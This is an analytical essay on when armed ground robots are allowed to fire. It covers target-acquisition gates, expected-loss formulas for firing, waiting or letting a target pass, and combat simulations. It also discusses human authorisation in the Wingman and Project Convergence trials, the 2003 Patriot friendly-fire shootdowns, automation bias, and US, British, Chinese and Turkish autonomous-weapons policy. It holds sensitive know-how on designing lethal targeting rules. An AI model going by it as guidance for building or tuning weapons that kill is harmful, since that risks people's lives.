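Letting the robot fire once it recognises a target as a tank, with the device as a second check, exposes as few friendly tanks as requiring identification does. The robot can also fire on the five enemy tanks that identification would miss. This rule still works when both sides use the same model of tank, and it lets the robot fire from the longer range at which it can recognise a tank. Requiring identification as well reduces the number of friendly tanks exposed to 0.15, provided the two tests fail independently.

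In the first row, all 20 civilian cars remain exposed because they carry no device and never reply. The device protects only friends in this example, and civilians rely on the acquisition level for protection, so a gate needs both safeguards wherever friends and civilians are both present.

Weapons that test their targets far more elaborately than a mine does have also hit friendly forces. CNAS, an American think tank, cites the US Army's Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system that was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in the first stages of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one of them, it shot down a British aircraft. These incidents alone do not give an error rate, because that would require knowing how many friendly aircraft the system handled correctly.

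### What waiting costs

So far we have assumed that the robot can reach every level without any drawback. In practice, a higher level requires more detail, which the robot usually gets by moving closer.

With the camera in the earlier example, observers recognise half of the vehicles at 5 km and identify half at 2.5 km. A robot driving towards a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) takes 250 seconds to get from the first range to the second. Observers identify 90% of the vehicles at about 1.4 km, which the robot reaches after another 110 seconds. If the target is driving towards the robot at the same speed, these times halve. If it is driving away at that speed, the robot gets no closer.

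The alternative is to stay at 5 km and lose targets. Suppose software labelled targets as well as people do at that range and gave no label when it could not tell. Of the 50 enemy tanks, the robot would then fire at 47 under a "tracked" gate, 25 under a "tank" gate and 5 or 6 under an identification gate. The "tank" gate would also halve the number of friendly tanks exposed to fire, from about 14 to 7 or 8, but only because the robot would fire half as often. Friendly tanks would still make up 23% of the tanks it fired at.

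Four minutes is a long time for the robot to be visible to a tank. If the robot has a 10% chance of being destroyed in each minute of the approach, its chance of surviving 250 seconds is 0.9^(250/60), or 64%. At 2% a minute, it is 92%. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on cover, smoke and how alert the enemy is, but they illustrate how much the risk of waiting can vary.

Military studies from around 2000 treat this drawback as decisive. Garamone quotes Major Bill McKean, who managed an American combat identification programme, as saying that weapons could kill from farther away than crews could tell friend from foe. According to McKean, the Defense Department examined stricter rules of engagement and found that rules strict enough to reduce friendly fire led to greater losses to the enemy. Garamone gives no numbers for this finding, and McKean's programme existed to develop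 identification devices, the main alternative to stricter rules.

Simulations for the Army Science Board support the same conclusion. Douglas and colleagues describe a battle in open desert between an American brigade and a well-equipped attacker. A brigade with the equipment of the time won but lost 28% of its systems, mostly to direct fire at close quarters. A proposed future brigade, which found the enemy with drones and struck from 5 to 20 km away, lost very little. For enemy tanks that get close, Douglas and colleagues want a weapon that can destroy them in under three seconds. They add that such short engagements may rule out using robots for direct fire, for technical or doctrinal reasons.

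In the executive summary of the same study, Braddock, Brauner and colleagues (2001) attribute much of the future force's survival to finding and engaging the enemy first. They list delay between sensing, deciding and acting among the main obstacles.

A strict gate causes a long wait when the target is far off and the camera shows little detail. At 500 m the same camera resolves 30 cycles across the vehicle, five times the standard value for identification, so a robot would usually have enough detail immediately. Software that labels several frames a second could then apply an identification gate within the three seconds, though it would still make labelling errors that more detail does not correct.

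The robot also does not always have to drive closer itself, because a drone or a second vehicle may already have a better view. Braddock and colleagues expected radar and sound to detect an object fairly reliably, and laser radar and other focused sensors to then determine what it was. Knowing where friendly forces are can also save time. Garamone reports that pilots without a data link used their first pass over a target to identify it and to confirm where friendly forces were. With the link, they could attack on the first pass, which also exposed them to less fire.

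Because a robot has no crew on board, a commander can let it hold fire when a tank crew would have to shoot, unless nearby soldiers depend on it.

### A rule for firing, waiting or letting the target pass

A Defense Science Board task force concluded in a late 1995 report to the Pentagon that friendly fire can never be entirely prevented and "must be reduced to a practical minimum in any given situation". One way to find that minimum is to estimate roughly how much harm each possible mistake would do.

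Suppose a robot has recognised a tank at 5 km and cannot yet tell whose it is. It can fire, wait until it can identify the model, or let the tank pass. The expected costs are:

Fire now: q × L

Wait, then decide: W + q × b × L + (1 − q) × a × M

Let it pass: (1 − q) × M

Here q is the probability that the tank is not an enemy, L is the loss from hitting a tank that is not an enemy, and M is the loss from sparing one that is. After waiting, the robot still fires at a fraction b of friendly tanks and spares a fraction a of enemy ones. W is the loss from the delay, including the risk to the robot, the harm the enemy may do in the meantime and the chance that the target escapes. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

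In the 100-vehicle example, 15 of the 65 tanks are friendly, so q is 0.23. With different models on each side, a and b are both 0.1. Count everything in units of one spared enemy tank, so that M is 1. If the robot is worth as much as that and has a 36% chance of being destroyed on the way, W is 0.36. (This leaves out the other parts of W, so it flatters waiting.) The answer then depends on L:

| Cost of hitting a friendly tank (L) | Fire now | Wait and identify | Let it pass |
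|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 6.92 | 1.13 | 0.77 |

If hitting a friendly tank is no worse than sparing an enemy one, the robot should fire at once. If it is ten times as bad, the robot should wait. If it is thirty times as bad, the risk of error is too high even after identification, and the robot should let the tank pass.

The mix of vehicles can affect the choice of level as much as the losses do. With L at 10, firing at once has the lowest expected loss when fewer than about 5% of the tanks in the area are friendly. Reliable news that a friendly company has left the area can therefore justify letting the robot fire at a lower acquisition level, and news that one may be lost there can justify requiring a higher level.

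If both sides use the same tank, the robot would incur W by waiting to identify it and still not know whose it is, so waiting is always worse than firing at once. Of the two remaining options, firing is better only if L is less than 50/15, or about 3.3. Above that, the robot needs a test of allegiance or an order from someone who knows more.

The same ratio, the number of enemy vehicles a gate permits fire at divided by the number of friendly and civilian ones, gives a quick check on any gate. Using the gate is better than never firing only if firing at one friendly or civilian vehicle does less harm than sparing that many enemy vehicles.

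| Gate | Enemy vehicles per wrong target |
|---|---|
| Detection | 1.5 |
| Tracked, or tank | 3.3 |
| Enemy's model, sides differ | 30 |
| Tank, no reply | 33 |
| Enemy's model (sides differ), no reply | 300 |

Nobody can calculate L from a sensor image. A friendly tank normally has people in it, so an estimate that counts only the vehicle will be far too low. The vehicle's appearance may not show whether anyone is on board. Douglas and colleagues proposed giving crewed and robotic vehicles the same exterior to hide from the enemy which ones held people. A friendly robot could not tell them apart either, so whoever sets L has to assume that the vehicle has a crew.

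Using a single figure for civilians and friendly soldiers is also crude. A commander might accept some risk to soldiers who know about the robot and can avoid its sector, but civilians have not agreed to that risk and may not know about it. The law also protects civilians regardless of the calculation, so commanders can use the rule only to choose among options that are already lawful. The rule is mainly useful for revealing the assumptions behind a gate. Someone who sets a "tank" gate when 15 of 65 tanks are friendly implicitly accepts that hitting a friendly tank is less than 3.3 times as bad as sparing an enemy one.

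### What combat simulations have tested

A simulation could check these calculations by running the same battle several times, changing the acquisition level required before the robot may fire, and counting enemy vehicles destroyed, friendly losses to enemy fire, friendly vehicles hit by their own side, and civilians hit. There is little public evidence of this kind, and most published simulations of armed robots in battle vary the equipment rather than the condition for firing.

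Around 2000, the US Army was planning Future Combat Systems, a force of light vehicles, robots and drones linked by a network. In *Exploring Advanced Technologies for the Future Combat Systems Program* (2002), Matsumura, Steeb and colleagues used detailed combat models to assess technologies for this force in a small-scale conflict. This RAND work supported the Army Science Board's study.

Douglas and colleagues report RAND's results for a battle in Kosovo. An enemy force invades along several routes, with a reinforced battalion already waiting in ambush. American airborne troops and marines hold two passes until a Future Combat Systems brigade can fight its way through. The measure is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy losses for each American loss.

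| American force | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|
| Brigade without ground robots | 1.59 |
| With ground robots | 1.79 |
| With ground robots, drones and smart munitions | 4.87 |

Ground robots improved the ratio by 13%, and the enemy destroyed 14 of them. Adding smart munitions and drones with sensors such as foliage-penetrating radar cut American losses by about half and greatly increased the enemy's. In this battle, detecting hidden enemies early and being able to hit them helped much more than the robots alone.

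That suggests information at long range is valuable, but it does not show which gate is best. The three runs compare forces with different equipment, and an exchange ratio does not show how many losses came from friendly fire. A permissive gate could raise the ratio by destroying more of the enemy, even if it also killed more friendly troops and civilians. Douglas and colleagues call for further work on how to use the ground robots.

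Later projects made the robots in such models more realistic. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute reports in *Robotic Simulation* that its engineers and RAND added software for robot planning, movement and control to two combat simulations, Janus and JCATS. Sulewski's *An Exploration of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems* used agent-based models, in which each simulated unit follows its own rules, to study drones in the planned force. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in a tabletop wargame. How robots move and who controls them are separate variables from the acquisition level required before they may fire.

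Finlay's *Closing the Loop with the Close Action Environment* describes an infantry simulation with an explicit firing condition. The software, from Australia's defence research organisation, models each soldier on a battlefield of 1 to 10 square kilometres. In most of the organisation's scenarios, soldiers by default stand still and fire their most suitable weapon when they identify an enemy. "Identify" here includes determining allegiance, so its meaning is closer to a rifleman's than to a sensor engineer's.

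Analysts can add other conditions, such as one that triggers an order only when a soldier acquires a chosen target and no friendly units are close to that target. An armed robot could use a similar condition alongside its acquisition level. It would need the locations of friendly units, which are easy to get in a simulation that places every unit itself but much harder to get in the field.

The software also lets a soldier act on someone else's report. In Finlay's example, a grenadier inside a building cannot see the attacking troops, but a civilian outside sees them and calls out their position. The grenadier moves into the open and, after a delay averaging three seconds, fires a grenade at that position. He may never have seen the target, so a rule based on his own acquisition level would not cover the shot. A robot that fires at positions reported by drones or other vehicles has the same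 problem, so its gate must specify what the other observer must have established and how old the report may be.

Finlay ran this example 200 times with different random numbers. The attackers stormed the building in 131 runs and retreated in 69, depending on whether the defenders caused a casualty early. The scenario includes no robots, and he built it to demonstrate the software rather than to represent a realistic battle. Still, the outcomes vary enough that one run per gate would prove little. Even with 200 runs, the 95% margin of error on the share of retreats is about 7 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two gates could be due to chance.

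Measuring rare mistakes takes even more runs. If a gate led to no friendly fire in 200 simulated battles, the 95% upper bound on the friendly fire rate would still be about 1.5% per battle. That bound would hold only for the simulated world, and only if the simulated robot mislabeled vehicles as often as its real software does. If the simulation gave every robot perfect labels, requiring identification before firing would look safer than it is whenever the two sides have different tanks.

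## Fire on order: keeping a person in the firing decision

Fire on order requires a person to authorise each engagement. This can help where no acquisition level separates friend from enemy, but only if the person has information that the robot lacks.

### From nomination to shot

Suppose the robot's software labels a vehicle 3 km away as a T-72. The engagement would then go roughly like this:

1. **Nominate.** The robot tracks the vehicle and adds it to a list of possible targets, with its label, confidence score and position.
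2. **Report.** The robot sends the operator live video or a still image.
3. **Check.** The operator compares the picture with other information, such as a map of friendly units, a second camera or a radio call to the neighbouring company.
4. **Authorise or refuse.** The operator's order names one tracked object and says how long the permission lasts.
5. **Aim and fire.** The robot confirms that it is still tracking that object and that the order is still valid, then aims and fires.

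The scene can change between the fourth step and the shot. A tank can move 100 m in ten seconds. The tracker can follow it, but the operator approved the shot based on the whole scene. In those ten seconds, a bus may stop behind the tank, the tank's crew may climb out with their hands up, or a friendly unit may report that it has just captured the tank. The tracker may also have switched to another vehicle.

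Live video and a stop command let the operator react to some of these changes. If the video arrives one second late and the operator needs another second to respond, the stop command comes too late for anything that happens in the last two seconds before the shot. A short time limit on the order, say five seconds, leaves less time for changes, but the operator still can't stop the shot in response to those in the last two seconds.

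If the link drops before the operator has given an order, the robot can keep tracking and hold fire. A link that drops after the order but before the shot is harder to handle, because the operator can no longer withdraw permission. The safest rule cancels the order at once. A looser rule lets the robot fire during the few seconds before the order expires, so that a half-second interruption doesn't prevent the shot, but nobody can stop the weapon during that time. Under either rule, the robot should send a new image when the link returns and wait for a new order.

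The robot should not switch to fire at will when it loses the link. If it did, an enemy with a jammer could remove the human check whenever he chose, and the same jamming might cut off reports of where friendly units are. Like identification queries, orders need encryption and a time code to stop an enemy from replaying them.

### The Wingman exercise of 2018

The US Army's Wingman project, which paired a crewed Humvee with an armed robotic one, shows how these steps work on a firing range. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 22 to 26 October 2018. One crew of soldiers and one of marines were the first troops to operate the system. Five people sat in the command vehicle: a driver from the engineering team, a commander, an operator for the long-range sight, another who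 drove the robot, and a gunner who controlled its weapon. The commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger.

The project's software could detect possible targets in the weapon's field of view, track one that a person had selected and keep the weapon aimed at it. The crews liked these functions in the simulator, but on the real vehicle the gunners aimed by remote control. The exercise therefore tested remote gunnery with human authorisation, and showed little about how people check the targets a robot nominates.

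Each run consisted of up to seven engagements, worth up to 100 points each. Targets appeared for 50 seconds, and evaluators scored the crew's performance, timing and communication. The two crews' results were:

| Type of run | Runs | Engagements | Passed | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (no ammunition) | 8 | 56 | 44 (79%) | 84 |
| Blank ammunition | 2 | 14 | 12 (86%) | 86 |
| Live ammunition | 4 | 22 | 11 (50%) | 62 |

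The live figures leave out six engagements in which the crews did not fire. The drop from dry to live fire is hard to interpret because in the dry and blank runs no round could miss and the commander judged when an engagement was complete. Safety rules also kept the robot stationary while its weapon held live ammunition.

The list of faults is more useful to someone designing a fire-on-order system. The weapon misfired several times. In one live run, it fired at too high an angle and the crew had to cease fire. In another, it kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. The gunner's video sometimes froze or blurred, and in some runs the crew lost all contact with the robot. The error message showed that communication was down but included no instructions, and the project was not using the lost-link settings in the robot's driving software.

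Recording a target's allegiance was also slow. The commander had to go through several menus to mark a target as friendly or hostile, and the crews asked for the sight operator to be able to do it. The gunner's display shown in *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) has a further problem, because it uses red to mean "detected" in the video and "hostile" on the map beside it. The video puts red boxes around the objects that the software has picked out, while the map marks a hostile target with a red diamond, a friendly one with a blue square and a possible one with a yellow symbol. A gunner under pressure could easily confuse the two meanings of red.

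### Project Convergence in 2020

At Project Convergence, a large Army trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, software nominated targets. Asymmetric Dialogue's *Army Robots Hunt Tanks in Project* (2020), a repost of a Breaking Defense article, describes two robots approaching a mock town. One stayed back to relay signals to the operators. The other moved in, spotted "enemy" forces and opened fire after a person approved. Its software then labelled another target as a T-72 tank, which was out of range of the robot's own weapons. The robot sent the target's details over the network and, after a person approved again, called in artillery. The general in charge described the computer vision as "nascent" but working.

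The trial was mainly about speed. According to the U.S. Army's *The most important thing the Army is doing*, Army leaders wanted to cut the time between identifying a target and striking it from minutes to seconds. Osborn's *Army Project Convergence Live Fire Event Brings New Warfare Tactics* reports a reduction from up to 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Neither figure measures how often the nominations were right.

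Faster machines also put more pressure on the person to decide quickly. A ten-second human check takes less than 1% of a 20-minute process but half of a 20-second one, so once the other steps are fast, the check is the obvious one to shorten.

On-board processing can also leave the person with less to check. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a Gray Eagle drone at the same trial that identified a threat by itself, without sending its raw sensor data to a command post. This saves time and radio capacity, but someone who receives only a label and a position can check whether friendly troops are there, not whether the object is really a T-72. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports that Army researchers want to bring such software to small drones to help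 squads find targets faster.

### What the person adds

The operator who gives the order to fire can add context that the image lacks. He or she may know that the neighbouring company captured a T-72 yesterday, or that a patrol is due back along this road. The order also makes a particular person answerable for the shot. But it adds no detail to the image. In the earlier example, an observer had a 35% chance of identifying the vehicle at 3 km, and the same limit applies to an operator watching the robot's video, which may have lost detail in transmission.

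Suppose two robots are both set to fire on order, and the software on each wrongly nominates 10 friendly vehicles as targets. One operator has independent information, such as a radio link to nearby units, and stops 8 of these engagements, so the robot fires at 2 friendly vehicles. The other operator has only the robot's image and label and stops 3, so the robot fires at 7.

The second operator may be as skilled as the first. The software picked these ten vehicles because they looked like enemy ones, and they may well look that way to a person too. So an operator who correctly recognises 80% of friendly vehicles in an ordinary test may do much worse on the ones the software gets wrong. To measure how much an operator adds, testers have to test operators on vehicles that the software has misidentified.

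Even an instant check has a drawback, because operators also refuse some correct nominations. Suppose each operator wrongly rejects 4 enemy vehicles. The first operator then saves two friendly vehicles for every enemy vehicle spared, so the check is worthwhile if hitting a friendly vehicle is more than half as bad as sparing an enemy one. For the second operator, the check is worthwhile only if hitting a friendly vehicle is more than 1.3 times as bad as sparing an enemy one.

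The label can also mislead the operator through automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. An operator who sees a box marked "T-72, 92%" may look for signs of a T-72 and overlook other details. A designer could reduce this effect by showing the label only after the operator has judged the image, though this would take a few more seconds.

### Measuring the operator's influence

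Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much of the outcome a person determines. Their measure looks at how uncertain the decision to engage remains once the software's label is known:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the software's label, "target" or "not a target", and Z is whether the weapon engages. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. For a yes-or-no event, it is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. If the operator always follows the label, no uncertainty remains and responsibility is 0, while a decision that has no connection with the label gives a responsibility of 1.

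Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator engages 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The weapon then engages half of all objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The label correctly predicts whether the weapon will engage 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the operator's responsibility is 47%. An operator who departs from the label only 1% of the time has a responsibility of 8%.

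Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon whose software classifies objects while an operator makes the final decision. The software and the operator each observe a different property of the object. The sensitivity of each is the distance between its average readings for targets and for other objects, measured in standard deviations. The operator knows how good the software is and combines the two sources in the best possible way. If 20% of objects are targets, the results are as follows:

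| Software's sensitivity relative to the operator's | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

Even a careful operator can have low responsibility values, because someone whose own information is much worse than the software's does best by following the label. The approval then becomes a formality. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that keep a person in the loop can be misleading, because they may expose operators to legal liability and self-blame for outcomes they barely influenced. Operators have more influence when they weigh mistakes very differently from the designers. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference raises responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

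In this model, an operator who must approve each shot can have the same responsibility as one who can only veto it, because both receive the same information. But the model leaves out time. If the operator is distracted or the link fails, a weapon that fires unless vetoed will still fire, whereas one that requires approval will not.

The formula measures the operator's influence, not whether the operator is right. An operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 100%. The formula also covers only the causes of an outcome, not who is legally or morally to blame. The figures in the table assume that the operator's observations are independent of the software's, but they are not when both work from the same image.

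### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system is the best-documented case of people supervising a weapon that labels its own targets. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

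The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes an encounter between a British Tornado and a Patriot battery at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, and the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

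The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's reply device had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it lacked the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could therefore reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and the crew could not see the wider air picture.

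The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. People decided to fire, but they had almost nothing to base the decision on except the computer's label and a missing reply.

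Two days later, according to Ding (2024), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile without hurting anyone.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But with the computers in automatic mode, only standby had been preventing a launch, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot.

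There had been no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars and believes that the interceptor found the F/A-18 with its own seeker when it reached the area. CNA instead reports that the system misclassified the F/A-18. It also reports that an early-warning aircraft was already identifying both jets as friendly, and that the Patriot operator had not examined the track before giving the order.

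The second shootdown is more instructive for a robot that fires on order, because the officer gave an order that led to a shot without meaning to authorise one. Designers can prevent this by making the fire order the only command that can release a shot, so that arming the weapon or changing its mode never does.

Opinions differ on whether better crews would have helped much. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force called for more operator control over the system. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer.

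Ding puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor developed the software. Users tested it only near the end, when changing the design was difficult and expensive. The faults in identifying friendly aircraft had already shown up in training exercises. Operational tests had also revealed that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

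Hawley's account shows that automation bias can come from an organisation as well as an individual. The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in the Patriot, then staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less. Long periods when the system worked well made operators less watchful, and one general described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

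### Delay, jamming and workload

Even a well-informed operator needs time to give an order. One comment in the feedback from the Wingman exercise was that most firefights are over in ten seconds. Taking ten seconds to give an order may not matter when the target is a parked tank several kilometres away, but it could lose the engagement at a street corner. An operator can save time by approving a group of vehicles in advance, but this leaves more to the software.

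If a robot holds fire whenever it has no radio link, an enemy can also easily stop it from firing by jamming the radio. Hills or buildings may block the signal too. The crews at Fort Benning could expect contact with their robot up to about 1 km, and at Yuma the Army used a second robot as a relay.

Workload limits how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose each robot nominates one object a minute and a proper check takes 20 seconds. An operator with three robots is busy all the time. With four, 80 seconds of work arrive every minute, so the operator must either let objects wait or cut each check to 15 seconds. The Wingman crews, by contrast, reported no information overload, and the soldier or marine driving the robot often had too little to do, but it took five people to run one robot and the vehicle they rode in.

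RAND's 2020 wargame is often relevant to this debate because it included jamming. Tarraf and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to pit an American company with robotic vehicles against a Russian force. Compared with both crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, the remotely operated ones had distinct disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait.

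This is weak evidence for letting robots fire at will. The experiment consisted of two games, one of them a baseline, and the vehicles' capabilities were postulated. In the journal version of the study, Tarraf and colleagues say the Army did not envisage vehicles that detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention. The autonomous vehicles' performance therefore depended on the rules the researchers wrote for them. The comparison also does not separate who drives the robot from who authorises its shots. A robot that drives itself and needs a link only for the order to fire would avoid some drawbacks of remote control.

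### When people misidentify the target

CNA also questions the benefit of asking a person, arguing that human approval at the trigger does not remove misidentification. Its main evidence is from Afghanistan, where misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. For example, a human commander had approved the Kunar attack.

On 12 February 2010, after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, American snipers saw a man climb out of a ditch with something that looked like a weapon. They killed him. Afghan police who were with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer. People with independent information were there, but the snipers did not receive it before they fired.

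Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, more time did not help either. A Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video at another site told the crew that children were present. The troops on the ground had to decide whether to attack, but the crew did not tell them about the children and described the vehicles in more threatening terms than the analysts had used. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

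CNA also cites a study which found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, although people controlled the drones and had high-resolution video. CNA blames complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and notes that the finding applies to that period and setting. A robot that sends its images to a distant operator could have the same problems.

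CNA proposes moving much of the human control to an earlier stage. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and placed snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery and air strikes. It caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in its own casualties. In the F/A-18 case, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Similarly, before an armed robot nominates any target, planners would settle where it may fire and which friendly units will pass.

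The Afghan figures show that people make serious mistakes, but not how often a human check fails, because casualty records leave out the shots that people rightly refused. The records also give no error rate for software in the same situations, so they cannot show that removing the person would have been safer.

People can also respond to evidence that nobody thought to program. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots saw survivors running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. They stopped firing and reported that they might have hit civilians. The clothing would not have stopped a robot whose gate tested only for the type of vehicle. CNA itself calls human judgement essential for autonomous weapons, but objects to relying on that judgement only at the trigger.

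The pilots noticed the clothing only after their first missiles had struck. An operator connected by radio could do the same only if the robot keeps sending video after the first shot and needs a new order for the next.

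## Military policy, law and the armed ground robots now in use

The US policy on autonomous weapons and the text that a UN expert group agreed in September 2026 both deal mainly with who chose the target and whether people can predict and limit what the weapon does. Neither makes an acquisition level a condition for autonomous fire, so an army that follows them still has to choose the level itself.

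### Who selects the target under Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. A robot that proposes tanks as targets but fires only when an operator orders it to is therefore semi-autonomous.

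Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sets the gate to "T-72" and sends out the robot has therefore not selected a target, and the robot is an autonomous weapon. Raising the gate from "tank" to "T-72" reduces the range of targets the robot can fire at but does not change its category.

The category matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For an armed ground robot, the rules work out like this:

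| How the robot is set up | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Fires only at a vehicle or formation the operator has selected, and has no other mode | No |
| Fires on order, but also has a fire-at-will mode | Yes |
| Fires at any T-72 in its sector | Yes |
| Fires at any armed person in its sector | Yes |
| Defends another robot against drones or vehicles while an operator supervises | No |

The last exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An armed robot with a supervisor watching could shoot down drones attacking a supply robot without this approval, but it would need the approval to fire at riflemen on its own.

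Before development begins, the officials must verify that the way the weapon selects and engages targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They must review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. A robot they approved for use against tanks in open desert would probably need another review before it was used against pick-ups in a town. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the military services must still review the weapon's legality separately.

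### Human judgement and testing

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing the sector, the hours and the permitted targets, so setting a firing gate may be part of the required judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

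The requirement on time and place is more concrete. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. A robot firing on detection would need this limit, and the requirement applies it at every acquisition level.

Under the directive, testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must test later changes to the software. The directive doesn't state minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on them. The 3,000 clean trials in the earlier example would be useful evidence, but reviewers would still have to decide whether one wrong engagement in 1,000 encounters was acceptable.

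The errors they have to consider include friendly fire, because an "unintended engagement" is any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. The US Department of Defense also defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as never engaging. This is the same trade-off as between L and M in the firing rule, but the Department does not assign them values.

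The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still describes the 2023 directive, and in July 2026 Tan was arguing that the directive's definitions needed an update. The changes since 2023 have been to the organisations around the directive. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that set deadlines for finalising the plan. These steps affect how quickly US forces acquire armed robots and who commands them, but they do not add a condition for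 firing.

### Britain, China and Türkiye

Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or control it through limits they set beforehand. A firing gate is one such limit. Like the American policy, the statement does not specify a target acquisition level.

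In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China proposed a much narrower category, covering only weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be terminated once started, are indiscriminate in effect, and can learn beyond what people expect. A robot that fires only at T-72 tanks and has a stop button would fall outside this category.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the UN group's September 2026 session that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also reads the agreed text as permitting autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised.

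A robot set to fire at T-72s while an operator holds a stop button would normally need senior approval in the United States. It might meet the British requirement if its limits suited the situation, and China's 2018 description would not cover it. The acquisition level alone would not determine how each country's policy applied to the robot.

### Distinction, precautions and doubt

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the harder test. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but customary law requires every state to distinguish civilians from fighters.

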